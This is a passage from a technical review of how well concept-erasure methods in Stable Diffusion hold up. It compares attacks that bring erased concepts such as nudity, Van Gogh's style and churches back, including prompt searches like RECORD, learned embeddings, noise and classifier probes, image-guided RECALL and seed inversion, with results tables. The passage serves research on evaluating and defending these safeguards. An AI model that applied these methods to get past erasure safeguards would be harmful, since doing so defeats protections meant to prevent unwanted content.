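Here y* is an ordinary prompt for the concept, such as "church", and E is the average over steps and over noisy latents made from pictures of the concept. If the edited model, given y, removes noise exactly as the original model did when given "church", it will draw the same churches. The score depends only on how the U-Net responds, so the best-scoring prompt doesn't have to resemble the word "church".

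Prompting4Debugging (P4D), from 2023, uses the same kind of score. It differs from RECORD mainly in how it handles discrete tokens. P4D adjusts continuous vectors and rounds them to the nearest real tokens, which can spoil a good solution. UnlearnDiffAtk, also from 2023, comes from the group that later built AdvUnlearn. For each position in the prompt, it adjusts a set of proportions over the vocabulary and then picks the token with the largest share. It doesn't need the original model, because it compares the edited model's estimate with the noise the program actually added.

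RECORD (Recalling Erased Concepts via Coordinate Descent) uses real tokens throughout, changing one at a time and keeping a change only if it lowers the loss. Because the number of prompts is finite, the search must eventually stop at a prompt that no single substitution can improve. A better prompt may still exist that differs in two or more tokens, but RECORD can't reach it if each of those changes raises the loss on its own. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no better prompt exists.

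All three programs use gradients from the edited model, so they need white-box access. Ring-A-Bell needs only a text encoder to find its prompts. It compares the embeddings of prompts that do and do not mention a concept, treats the average difference as the concept's direction, and looks for tokens whose embedding lies in that direction. A tester can then try the prompts on a model that can be reached only through text input. Because the search gets no feedback from the model under test, a low ASR may only mean that the prompts suited a different model. Newer black-box tests get some feedback by having a language model write prompts, score the resulting images, and revise the prompts.

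| Instrument | What it searches | Access to the edited model |
|---|---|---|
| P4D | Tokens, by way of continuous vectors | White-box, plus the original model |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Tokens, by way of proportions over the vocabulary | White-box |
| RECORD | Tokens, changed one at a time | White-box, plus the original model |
| Ring-A-Bell | Tokens whose embedding points towards the concept | None during the search |
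| Circumventing Concept Erasure | The vector of an invented word | White-box |

### Vectors that no words produce

Circumventing Concept Erasure (CCE), from 2023, gives the model a new word and learns a vector for it from pictures of the erased concept, without changing the model's weights. No token in the vocabulary has that vector, so nobody could type it. The researchers suspected that erasure methods were acting as a kind of input filter that blocks the usual wording, and a learned vector avoids that wording.

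Beerens and colleagues' own embedding test allows even more freedom because it learns the whole prompt embedding. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this embedding has 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 59,136 numbers, which is 3.6 times as many as in the latent of an image. A 64-token prompt carries at most about 1,000 bits, roughly the size of a 125-character sentence in a file. A learned embedding therefore has far more room than a prompt for information about churches that the edited model may have lacked.

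This makes success with an embedding weaker evidence that the weights kept the concept. However, the embedding of any prompt is among those the search could find, so in principle the best embedding does at least as well as the best prompt. Failure to find a working embedding is therefore stronger evidence of erasure than failure to find a working prompt, provided that the embedding search was effective.

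### How Beerens and colleagues set up their comparison

The study appeared on 24 February 2025 and was revised on 19 May. It covers nine erasure methods. Six have an edited model for Van Gogh's style, and a partly different six have edited models for the three objects and for nudity. Scissorhands has edited models for the objects and nudity but not for Van Gogh's style.

Beerens and colleagues ran P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and RECORD on every model and gave each search 64 tokens. Each search produced 50 prompts, and they generated 10 pictures from each prompt, or 500 per search. P4D and RECORD started from random tokens. UnlearnDiffAtk started with the concept's ordinary prompt in its first few positions, because otherwise it achieved almost nothing.

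A classifier built on another diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, decides what each picture shows. It adds noise to the picture, estimates that noise once for each label in a list, and chooses the label with the smallest error, averaged over ten samples. If "a photorealistic image of church" gives an error of 0.10 and all the other labels give 0.12 or more, the picture counts as a church. The style list has 50 painters, the object list has 50 objects, and the nudity list has four labels. Each list also has one empty label for pictures that match none of the others.

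Using one classifier for every concept makes the concepts easier to compare, but this classifier is poorly suited to detecting nudity. It chooses from five labels for nudity instead of 51, so it is more likely to label a strange picture as nudity by accident. The classifier also relies on Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose filtered training data contained fewer examples of nudity. It detected nudity in 87.6% of the unedited model's pictures, compared with 98.8% for churches.

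Pooling ten pictures from each prompt also hides how the successes are spread across prompts. An ASR of 8.6% means that 43 of the 500 pictures showed the concept. These could come from five prompts that almost always work or from 43 prompts that each work once in ten tries. If one picture out of ten were enough to count a prompt as successful, the same ASR could become anything from 10% to 86%, depending on the spread.

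### What the prompt searches recalled

All figures in the next two tables are ASRs in percent. "Plain prompt" means that the tester simply asked for the concept.

| Van Gogh's style | Plain prompt | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 3.4 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 64.0 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 17.6 | 27.2 | 25.4 | 76.8 |
| Concept Ablation | 32.2 | 49.8 | 17.0 | 94.0 |
| SPM | 45.4 | 54.8 | 34.6 | 95.6 |
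| UCE | 52.8 | 67.2 | 42.8 | 97.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 33.0 |

| Concept | Method | Plain prompt | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | EraseDiff | 2.0 | 16.0 | 2.6 | 61.2 |
| | ESD | 20.2 | 24.6 | 4.8 | 75.2 |
| | SalUn | 4.4 | 28.8 | 5.4 | 71.4 |
| | Scissorhands | 1.0 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 8.6 |
| | SPM | 84.6 | 51.6 | 22.8 | 92.2 |
| | AdvUnlearn | 1.6 | 7.0 | 1.4 | 57.0 |
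| Garbage truck | EraseDiff | 20.4 | 9.4 | 16.0 | 40.8 |
| | ESD | 6.2 | 18.8 | 3.8 | 38.8 |
| | SalUn | 9.0 | 21.0 | 17.0 | 58.0 |
| | Scissorhands | 9.2 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| | SPM | 28.4 | 35.8 | 29.2 | 66.4 |
| | AdvUnlearn | 0.2 | 34.2 | 0.2 | 50.0 |
| Parachute | EraseDiff | 3.8 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 15.4 |
| | ESD | 0.8 | 11.6 | 2.4 | 44.6 |
| | SalUn | 1.2 | 20.6 | 2.4 | 48.8 |
| | Scissorhands | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
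| | SPM | 29.8 | 15.6 | 6.8 | 60.4 |
| | AdvUnlearn | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 35.6 |
| Nudity | EraseDiff | 7.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| | ESD | 49.2 | 37.6 | 19.2 | 70.6 |
| | SalUn | 1.8 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| | Scissorhands | 2.0 | 9.6 | 2.0 | 21.2 |
| | SPM | 49.6 | 28.8 | 2.5 | 69.0 |
| | AdvUnlearn | 38.4 | 17.0 | 14.2 | 39.2 |

The published numbers contain two small errors, neither of which affects the comparison. The plain-prompt figures for church under EraseDiff (2.0%) and SalUn (4.4%) are swapped in the study's table of embedding results. The 2.5% figure for UnlearnDiffAtk against SPM on nudity must be a misprint or come from a different total, because 2.5% of 500 pictures is 12.5.

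RECORD recalled erased concepts more often than the other two searches in 27 of the 30 combinations of method and concept, often by a wide margin. After ESD, RECORD brought back Van Gogh's style in 64.0% of pictures, compared with 6.6% for P4D and 5.4% for UnlearnDiffAtk. Testing with only those two would suggest that ESD had erased the style almost completely. After AdvUnlearn, the model drew a garbage truck in one picture out of 500 when asked for one, but in half of them when given RECORD's prompts.

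In 16 of the 30 combinations, UnlearnDiffAtk recalled the concept less often than the plain prompt did, and P4D did worse than the plain prompt in nine. The clearest case is SPM, which drew churches in 84.6% of pictures when asked for them, but in only 22.8% with UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts. SPM had barely erased churches, but someone who ran only that search would have concluded that it resists fairly well.

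UnlearnDiffAtk may have done poorly partly because the set-up, which made it optimise 64 tokens, did not suit it. For nudity erased with ESD, Zhang and colleagues, who helped to develop UnlearnDiffAtk, reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 73.24%, while Beerens and colleagues got 19.2%. The two studies also differ in prompts, classifier and scoring, so the gap does not reflect the search alone. It is still a reason not to treat an ASR as a fixed property of the edited model.

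RECORD did worse than the plain prompt in three combinations: EraseDiff on nudity, and Scissorhands on garbage trucks and parachutes. The Scissorhands model produced a garbage truck in 9.2% of pictures with the plain prompt, the most effective one available, but in only 1.0% with RECORD's prompts. RECORD's ASR of 1.0% therefore understates how easily the model can still produce garbage trucks. A fairer figure for each model is the highest ASR that any prompt achieved, including the plain one.

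### Whether Scissorhands is the hardest to recall from

Beerens and colleagues write that Scissorhands "is the hardest to recall from", although recall is still possible. Their prompt results for the three objects support this. The table below lists the highest ASR from any of the four tests above, which is stricter on Scissorhands than using RECORD alone.

| Concept | Scissorhands | Lowest figure among the other five methods |
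|---|---|---|
| Church | 8.6 | 57.0 (AdvUnlearn) |
| Garbage truck | 9.2 | 38.8 (ESD) |
| Parachute | 2.2 | 15.4 (EraseDiff) |
| Nudity | 21.2 | 7.0 (EraseDiff) |

Scissorhands leads by so much on the objects that the choice of search makes little difference. On nudity, however, EraseDiff and SalUn resisted better. RECORD's prompts succeeded 21.2% of the time against Scissorhands, compared with 2.4% against EraseDiff and 9.0% against SalUn. AdvUnlearn did worse than Scissorhands, at 39.2%, and SPM and ESD did much worse, at around 70%.

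Beerens and colleagues repeated the RECORD searches with shorter prompts and got the same order each time, which makes it less likely that the nudity result is a fluke. The repeats matter because, if pictures from the same prompt tend to give the same result, 500 pictures carry little more information than 50 would. In the worst case, the 12-point gap between Scissorhands and SalUn is then less than two standard errors. The table below gives the ASR with 16, 32 and 64 tokens.

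| Concept | EraseDiff | SalUn | Scissorhands | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 34.8 / 43.6 / 61.2 | 52.8 / 66.6 / 71.4 | 4.6 / 5.4 / 8.6 | 42.4 / 55.6 / 57.0 |
| Garbage truck | 18.8 / 34.0 / 40.8 | 43.0 / 60.4 / 58.0 | 1.6 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 63.8 / 59.6 / 50.0 |
| Parachute | 6.0 / 10.0 / 15.4 | 32.8 / 35.4 / 48.8 | 2.0 / 1.0 / 2.0 | 17.2 / 26.2 / 35.6 |
| Nudity | 3.6 / 2.2 / 2.4 | 5.2 / 6.6 / 9.0 | 23.6 / 22.0 / 21.2 | 48.4 / 51.6 / 39.2 |

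Longer prompts usually recall more, as expected, since the search has more tokens to work with. The ASR rises most steeply for ESD on Van Gogh, from 26.2% to 40.0% and then 64.0%. On Scissorhands the extra tokens made hardly any difference, except on churches, where the ASR nearly doubled but stayed low. For AdvUnlearn on garbage trucks, the ASR fell from 63.8% with 16 tokens to 50.0% with 64. The most likely explanation is that the search was less effective in the larger space. GPU memory limited RECORD to judging candidates from one image at a time, which makes the scores noisy.

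No Scissorhands model for Van Gogh's style was tested, so the results neither support nor contradict the claim for that style. Guessing from the results on objects would be risky, because a style depends on texture and colour across the whole picture, and AdvUnlearn was the best of the six methods on Van Gogh but far from the best on garbage trucks.

Of six methods, Scissorhands made three objects by far the hardest to recall with a prompt. Beerens and colleagues attribute this to the damage Scissorhands does to image quality. They may well be right, but the damage wouldn't explain the nudity result unless it differs from one model to another.

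### What the learned embeddings recalled

For the embedding test, the searchers used two objectives. One asks the edited model to estimate the noise that the program really added:

L₁(c) = E ‖ε̂(zₜ, t, c) − ε‖²

The other asks it to match the original model's estimate, as RECORD does:

L₂(c) = E ‖ε̂(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂₀(zₜ, t, c*)‖²

Here c is the embedding under search and c* is the embedding of an ordinary prompt for the concept. L₁ rewards an embedding for predicting the noise correctly, while L₂ rewards it for reproducing the original model's predictions, including its errors. Both objectives use pictures generated by the original model. For each objective, Beerens and colleagues learned 500 embeddings per model and generated one picture from each, so every picture comes from a separate search, unlike in the prompt test.

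Each cell gives the ASR in percent with L₁ and then with L₂. A dash means that the study has no result.

| Method | Van Gogh | Church | Garbage truck | Parachute | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 99.8 / 99.8 | 95.6 / 100.0 | 98.0 / 98.8 | 91.2 / 99.4 | 98.4 / 98.2 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 99.8 / 99.8 | – | – | – | – |
| Concept Ablation | 99.4 / 100.0 | – | – | – | – |
| UCE | 91.4 / 98.4 | – | – | – | 96.8 / 98.8 |
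| SPM | 100.0 / 99.4 | 98.0 / 99.8 | 98.0 / 99.6 | 73.6 / 46.6 | 99.6 / 98.6 |
| SalUn | – | 99.4 / 100.0 | 99.6 / 100.0 | 63.0 / 61.6 | 99.4 / 99.8 |
| EraseDiff | – | 99.4 / 100.0 | 98.4 / 100.0 | 89.6 / 93.8 | – |
| Scissorhands | – | 22.8 / 64.6 | 18.0 / 3.8 | 4.8 / 1.2 | 83.0 / 87.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 92.8 / 99.0 | 96.6 / 100.0 | 96.2 / 92.4 | 46.6 / 44.8 | 98.6 / 96.8 |
| *Unedited model, plain prompt* | 99.4 | 98.8 | 93.4 | 84.0 | 87.6 |

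For most methods, the erased concept returns. ESD, which had looked strong on Van Gogh before RECORD, produced Van Gogh pictures 99.8% of the time. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests erasure through several kinds of input, also found that the methods it covers reliably suppress a concept requested in basic prompts, but that the concept often returns with learned embeddings.

Scissorhands is the exception, but only for some concepts. Its ASR rose from 8.6% with the best prompts to 64.6% with learned embeddings for churches, and from 21.2% to 87.6% for nudity. The nudity figure equals the unedited model's classifier score for a plain prompt, so by this measure the erasure had no remaining effect. The highest ASR was 18.0% for garbage trucks and 4.8% for parachutes.

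The results for nudity also changed with embeddings. RECORD's prompts had recalled nudity less often from SalUn than from Scissorhands, but embeddings recalled it from SalUn in 99.8% of pictures. SalUn's low ASR with prompts is therefore weak evidence that its weights no longer hold the concept. EraseDiff had the lowest ASR for nudity with RECORD's prompts, at 2.4%, but was not tested with embeddings for that concept. Its ASR for churches rose from 61.2% with prompts to 100.0% with embeddings, and SalUn's result for nudity rose too, so EraseDiff's 2.4% may well not hold.

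The low figures for garbage trucks and parachutes don't prove that no better embedding exists, because the search can miss one. AdvUnlearn keeps the original U-Net, so the embedding that the original text encoder gives for the plain prompt still works. For parachutes, that embedding scores 84.0%, but the search reached only 46.6%.

For garbage trucks, the search on AdvUnlearn reached 96.2%, slightly above the 93.4% of the known answer. The search therefore works for that concept on an intact U-Net, which makes Scissorhands' 18.0% for garbage trucks better evidence of resistance than its 4.8% for parachutes. But the search may work less well on a U-Net that Scissorhands has altered. Under L₂, it produced garbage trucks in 3.8% of pictures, compared with 9.2% for the plain prompt. The plain prompt also has an embedding, so the search missed at least one better answer.

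The choice of objective matters more for Scissorhands than for any other method. Switching from L₁ to L₂ nearly tripled the ASR for churches but cut it to about a fifth for garbage trucks. Since two reasonable objectives gave such different results, a third could plausibly achieve a higher ASR than either, so the figures in the table are minimums.

These results are also somewhat unfair to AdvUnlearn, because someone who can feed vectors into the model could just as easily replace the edited text encoder with the original one. For a company that offers only a text box, AdvUnlearn's prompt results are the relevant ones.

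### Recalling embeddings lie close to almost any starting point

Beerens and colleagues also looked at where the successful embeddings are. They started some searches close to the concept, using the prompt "a painting in the style of van Gogh" followed by random characters, and started others far from it, using random characters alone. They measured how far each search moved using cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. In every region they sampled, they found an embedding near the starting point that made the model produce Van Gogh's style. They show the results for ESD and report that the other edited models behave the same way.

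Searches that began near the original prompt's embedding moved away from it, more so in the edited models than in the unedited one. One possible explanation is that erasure changed the model's response mainly around that prompt, so the search had to leave the area to recover the concept. RECORD's prompts moved in much larger jumps than the embeddings did and stayed far from the original prompt throughout.

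There is probably always a nearby embedding that brings back the erased concept because embeddings are so large. Suppose that the U-Net's response changes in proportion to each number in the embedding. If a search shifts all 59,136 numbers by 0.001, each in the useful direction, the combined effect equals that of shifting one number by about 59. The new embedding is almost the same as the old one, yet the picture can be completely different. The same effect occurs in image classifiers, where changes too small to see can change the label.

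Beerens and colleagues ran the same searches on the unedited model and found no clear difference in how the starting points clustered. An intact Stable Diffusion will also generate a Van Gogh-style image from a slightly altered version of random text. The neighbourhood result may therefore concern diffusion models in general more than erasure. It shows only that erasure failed to remove a fragility the models already had.

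This is still a problem for anyone designing an erasure method. If an embedding that recalls the concept lies near almost every point in the space, a developer can't cover the whole space by finding such embeddings and training the model to ignore them, or by blocking prompts whose embeddings come too close to the concept's name. Filtering text is somewhat more promising, because tokens reach only scattered points in the space and most of the embeddings that recall the concept correspond to no prompt. But RECORD's results show that enough prompts still recall the concept to undermine a filter, and that these prompts needn't contain anything the filter would associate with Van Gogh.

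Beerens and colleagues conclude from these searches, and from a comparison of activations near the U-Net's bottleneck, that erased models "can always be recalled". Their evidence doesn't support so general a claim. They plot only successful searches for Van Gogh's style, which none of their Scissorhands models had erased. For Scissorhands on parachutes, 500 searches with each of the two objectives produced 24 and 6 recognisable pictures respectively. Embeddings that recall parachutes may also surround every starting point in that model, but the searches almost always failed to find them.

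## Tests without prompt search: images, noise and further training

Most embedding searches failed to bring parachutes back after Scissorhands. The model may have lost the ability to draw parachutes, or it may still have the ability but need something other than a text input to use it. To check for the second possibility, testers use an ordinary or empty prompt and change the noise, a partly finished picture, the seed or the model's weights.

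These tests differ in how much information about the concept they give the model, as the table shows. The last column covers Scissorhands on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| What the tester changes | What this tells the model about the concept | Claim the test mainly bears on | Result for Scissorhands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added during sampling | Nothing | Plain prompts no longer produce the concept | Unknown |
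| A partly finished picture | Its layout or surroundings | The weights no longer hold the concept | Unknown |
| The sampling path, steered by a classifier | What the classifier has learned | No tested input brings the concept back | Unknown |
| An image given alongside the prompt | What a reference picture shows | No tested input brings the concept back | Unknown |
| The seed, calculated from a picture | Almost the whole picture | No tested input brings the concept back | Rebuilds pictures as well as the unedited model |
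| The weights, by training on the concept | What the training pictures show | The weights no longer hold the concept | Unknown |
| The weights, by training on other things | Nothing | The weights no longer hold the concept | Unknown |

### Avoidance and destruction

Bayes' rule makes the distinction that Lu and colleagues draw between avoidance and destruction more precise:

p(x | c) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x)

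Here x is an image and c is the prompt. The factor p(x) is how likely the model is to generate x without a prompt, and p(c | x) is how well the prompt fits x. Avoidance only steers the model away from a concept by changing p(c | x), while destruction changes p(x).

Suppose the unedited model draws a church in one out of 1,000 pictures without a prompt, and the prompt "church" fits churches 10,000 times better than anything else. With the prompt, about 91% of its pictures then show churches. An edit that makes the prompt fit everything equally well lowers that share to one in 1,000. An edit that instead makes unprompted churches a million times rarer lowers it to about one in 100,000.

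A tester who only types "church" would see almost no churches in either case. But the model that avoids churches still generates them as often as before when it has no prompt, so steering it towards them in some other way could work.

### Finishing a picture that another model began

Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods, but not Scissorhands. The seven were UCE, RECE, the two versions of ESD, gradient ascent, STEREO and Task Vector. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

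In their completion probe, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 sampling steps, and the edited model finishes the picture with the ordinary prompt. After these first steps the latent is still mostly noise, but it already contains rough shapes. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on concepts the edit should have left alone, where higher is better.

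| Method | Plain prompt | Learned embedding | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
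| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |

The learned-embedding test and both completion tests rank the seven methods in the same order. These tests give the model very different kinds of help, so the agreement suggests that they detect the same property of the edited models.

Gradient ascent models also finished pictures that the original model had begun, yet only 3.2% of the results showed the erased concept. They can still draw other things, since the classifier recognised 52.2% of those. The original model's start therefore doesn't guarantee a church, and when a UCE model finishes one, much of it must come from the UCE model's own weights. This is strong evidence that UCE works by avoidance.

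The three methods that resisted best also did the most harm to other concepts. The two categories are less distinct than their names suggest. For example, STEREO resisted learned embeddings well, but its figure rose from 3.2% to 21.2% when the original model ran five more steps.

Lu and colleagues also tried inpainting, in which the model fills in a hidden square at the centre of a picture. This test is harder to interpret because the square covers only about a fifth of the picture. The classifier was apparently given the rest too, since it still recognised the concept in 61.7% of pictures from gradient ascent. The rate was 77.7% for the unedited model and between 63.8% and 69.1% for the other six methods.

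The CLIP scores are more useful because Lu and colleagues computed them on the hidden square alone. The unedited model scored 29.5. UCE, ESD-x and RECE scored between 26.3 and 26.9, gradient ascent scored 24.8, and STEREO had the lowest score, at 22.7. Task Vector scored 25.9 and still filled in recognisable objects, although it had withstood the search for embeddings.

### Adding noise or a classifier

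Many samplers are deterministic given a seed, but others add a little fresh noise at every step. Lu and colleagues probed the edited model by adding more noise than usual, so that the latent would reach regions it normally doesn't reach under that model. For each prompt, they generated 24 images at different noise levels and kept the one with the highest CLIP score.

| Sampler | ESD-u | ESD-x | UCE |
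|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sampler with some noise (DDIM) | 13.8 | 20.6 | 18.3 |
| Another standard noisy sampler (DDPM) | 13.0 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| Probe with extra noise | 27.7 | 30.7 | 21.9 |

The first two rows may be more important than the others. Lu and colleagues report that these models produced the concept close to 0% of the time with the usual deterministic sampler. Switching to a standard noisy sampler raised this to between 13% and 21%, with no search and no extra information about the concept. A low ASR for plain prompts therefore depends partly on the sampler, a setting that ordinary users change.

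The further gain from the noise probe is less certain, because keeping the best of 24 pictures raises the score even if the extra noise does nothing. Lu and colleagues do not say that they did the same for the standard samplers. UCE's increase of about four percentage points over DDIM could easily come from this selection. For one concept, church, they report that the probe succeeded where both a learned embedding and UnlearnDiffAtk failed.

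They also sketch a proof that noise gives an erased concept a probability above zero of reappearing. They assume that the edited model still responds to the concept somewhere among its noisy latents, then show that random noise can carry the sampler there. This is correct but weak, because random noise can in principle carry a sampler anywhere. The probability could be one in ten or too small ever to matter.

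The classifier probe adds a small network that estimates from a noisy latent whether the picture contains the concept. At every step, the sampler moves the latent in the direction that raises the classifier's score. Lu and colleagues report that this brought back traces of concepts even in models where their other probes had failed. However, the classifier was trained on examples of the concept, such as churches, so it may supply knowledge that the model has lost.

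In their last test, they strengthen the erasure and look at what the model draws in place of the concept. With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the concept gradually degrades and the pictures drift towards a similar one. ESD switches more abruptly to a wide variety of pictures, much like those a model produces without a prompt. This fits the distinction between destruction and avoidance, although the evidence comes largely from comparing pictures by eye. Scissorhands also raises the forget loss, as gradient ascent does, but it is unknown whether it would behave the same way.

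### Giving the model an image as well as a prompt

Stable Diffusion can start from a user's image instead of pure noise. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back*, used this to build RECALL, a search that adjusts the image and leaves the prompt unchanged, guided by one reference picture of the erased concept. The search needs white-box access to the edited model, but not to the original.

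RECALL compares the edited model's noise estimates for two latents under the same prompt c:

L = ‖ε̂(z_ref, t, c) − ε̂(z_adv, t, c)‖²

Here z_ref is a noisy latent of the reference picture and z_adv is a noisy latent of the image being optimized. If both have the same noise, the loss is zero when the two images are identical. The search therefore moves the image towards a picture of the concept. It also starts from a mixture of the reference and random noise, and blends in a little more of the reference as it runs.

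Liu and colleagues tested ten erasure methods: ESD, Forget-Me-Not, SPM, UCE, AdvUnlearn, RECE, MACE, DoCo, Receler and ConceptPrune. They did not test Scissorhands. The table gives the average ASR across the ten methods, in percent. The noise and classifier probes are two variants of Lu and colleagues' tests, and their labels suggest which is which.

| Test | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute |
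|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 24.3 | 59.6 | 26.4 | 19.0 |
| Noise probe | 40.3 | 56.0 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| Classifier probe | 57.0 | 48.0 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| Reference picture without a prompt | 9.0 | 0.0 | 15.2 | 83.2 |
| Reference picture with the prompt | 27.7 | 37.2 | 34.6 | 69.2 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 63.9 | 97.2 | 62.4 | 59.8 |
| RECALL | 80.8 | 97.4 | 73.4 | 97.0 |

RECALL has the highest average in every column, from 73.4% to 97.4%. On two further sets of nudity prompts, it averaged 88.2% and 65.4%.

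The control tests show that these success rates should be interpreted differently for different concepts. For parachutes, the reference picture alone, with no prompt or search, produced an image counted as a success 83.2% of the time. Much of RECALL's 97.0% could therefore come from the picture, so the result is poor evidence that the model's weights retained the concept. For Van Gogh's style, the reference alone produced no successes, but a prompt search had already reached 97.2%, so adding the image revealed almost nothing more about how well the unlearning methods resist attack.

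The results for churches and nudity are more informative. For churches, RECALL reached 73.4%, compared with 34.6% for the unaltered reference image with the prompt. But RECALL checks its output repeatedly and stops as soon as the classifier detects the concept, so it has more chances both to succeed and to be counted as a success by mistake. If each simple control was tried only once, the gap overstates the effect of the search.

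Liu and colleagues argue that RECALL recovers the erased concept rather than merely altering the reference picture. Its pictures were about as varied as those from text prompts and much more varied than those from the reference alone. RECALL also worked with other reference pictures from the internet and on edited versions of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1. The variety reasonably suggests some recovery, but it doesn't establish how much of each picture came from the model's weights.

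These averages also hide large differences between unlearning methods. Liu and colleagues found that earlier tests were much less effective against methods trained to withstand attack, such as AdvUnlearn. Their ASRs can't be compared with those of Beerens and colleagues, whose figures for UnlearnDiffAtk on churches were all below 23%.

### Rebuilding a picture from its seed

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* is the only study here that tested Scissorhands on Stable Diffusion. It covers nine erasure methods, and its Scissorhands models were edited to erase nudity, church, garbage truck, parachute and tench (a fish). The researchers started with a picture of the erased concept and used inversion, which works backwards through the sampling steps, to find a seed. They then ran the edited model forwards from that seed, with the picture's caption as the prompt, to see whether the picture came back.

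They scored the copy by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares two pictures pixel by pixel. A higher score means a closer match, and at 30 decibels the typical error is about 3% of the brightness range. They also ran a classifier on the copies and measured how plausible the seeds were as random noise. The last column of the table shows how far the erased concept's seeds were from ordinary noise, divided by the same distance for ordinary photographs. A high ratio would mean that the concept was unusually hard to reach. Each cell gives the result for the unedited model first, then for Scissorhands.

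| Concept | PSNR in decibels | Concept detected (%) | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 34.21 / 34.32 | 100 / 100 | 1.37 / 0.80 |
| Church | 28.71 / 28.71 | 96 / 96 | 2.06 / 2.17 |
| Parachute | 32.47 / 32.48 | 96 / 94 | 2.17 / 2.22 |
| Garbage truck | 28.97 / 29.01 | 82 / 86 | 1.98 / 1.05 |
| Tench | 31.41 / 31.41 | 78 / 76 | 0.52 / 1.03 |

The Scissorhands models rebuilt the pictures as well as the unedited model did. The classifier found parachutes in 94% of the rebuilt parachute pictures, compared with at most 4.8% of the pictures made from learned embeddings. If "erased" is taken narrowly to mean that no tested input brings the concept back, Scissorhands erased none of the five concepts.

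It is much weaker evidence that the weights still hold the concepts. A sampling step computes roughly

zₜ₋₁ = a zₜ − b ε̂(zₜ, t, c)

where a and b are known numbers. Inversion solves the same equation for zₜ. Suppose that a ruined U-Net always estimated the noise as zero. Each step would then only multiply the latent by a, and inversion would divide by a. The two would cancel exactly, and the model would rebuild every picture as well as the autoencoder allows, although its U-Net knew nothing at all. A high PSNR therefore mostly shows that the steps can be reversed.

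The researchers were aware that inversion might be too powerful, which is why they also checked the seeds. In the example above, the seed would just be a rescaled picture and would not have the right size for random noise. Their measure of plausibility is the negative log-likelihood of the seed:

NLL(z) = (k/2) ln 2π + ½ Σ zᵢ²

Here k is 16,384, the number of values in the latent. For random seeds, this averages about 23,250 with a standard deviation of about 90.

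The formula depends on the seed only through the sum of its squared values, so the test measures the seed's overall length and cannot detect patterns within it. A seed of all 1s would get almost exactly the average score, although no random generator would ever produce one. A church seed could likewise have a normal length while containing a faint outline of the church. *M-ErasureBench* treats this as expected, since inverted latents inherently preserve information about the concept. The finding that the seeds are "likely" therefore does not show that users would come across them by chance.

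One experiment shows that inversion doesn't work equally well on every image. The researchers cut a picture of a church into small patches and shuffled them. A model with churches erased reconstructed the shuffled picture at only 15 decibels, compared with 26.3 for the intact one. The shuffled picture's seed had an NLL of 23,890, about seven standard deviations above average, while the intact picture's seed was about two below. So a church is a more natural picture for the model than a jumble of patches. But the same might well be true of a model trained on other buildings and no churches, and the study didn't test one.

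The nudity result shows a problem with the relative distance, because dividing one distance by the other hides changes that affect pictures of every kind. In Scissorhands, the seeds for both nudity and ordinary photographs had moved far from normal. By the study's measure, the distance for nudity was about seven times what it was in the unedited model, and for ordinary photographs about twelve times. Scissorhands' relative distance was 0.80, which, taken alone, would suggest that nudity is easier to reach than ordinary scenes. EraseDiff had a similar shift. For churches and parachutes, the Scissorhands seeds were about as normal as those of the unedited model.

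A second inversion method gave similar results for nudity, though the models differed slightly more. Scissorhands rebuilt images at 28.9 decibels, and the classifier detected nudity in 97% of the copies. The unedited model reached 30.1 decibels and 99%, and SalUn had the lowest figures, at 27.0 decibels and 86%.

The study also found many different seeds for the same erased picture. The researchers started from unrelated photographs, adjusted each one's latent until the decoder turned it into the target picture, and then inverted the resulting latents. The unedited model again gave similar results. At least part of the variety must come from the decoder, which turns many different latents into nearly the same picture and which these erasure methods don't edit. The many seeds therefore make it hard to block them one by one, but they don't show how much an erasure removed.

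A more direct test of the starting noise would search for it without using a finished picture as the target. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes such a search, called IVO, which also encourages the result to match the prompt.

### Comparing routes on the same models

Different studies use different classifiers and concepts, so it is hard to tell which route is most effective. *M-ErasureBench* avoids this by running several tests on the same three methods: ESD, UCE and Receler, which attaches small erasers to the model and trains them to resist hostile prompts. It did not include Scissorhands. The concepts are the ten classes of CIFAR-10, such as airplane, cat and truck. The figures are the percentage of pictures in which an object detector found the concept, which was 96.1% for the unedited model with a plain prompt.

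| Test | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Ring-A-Bell prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the edited model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
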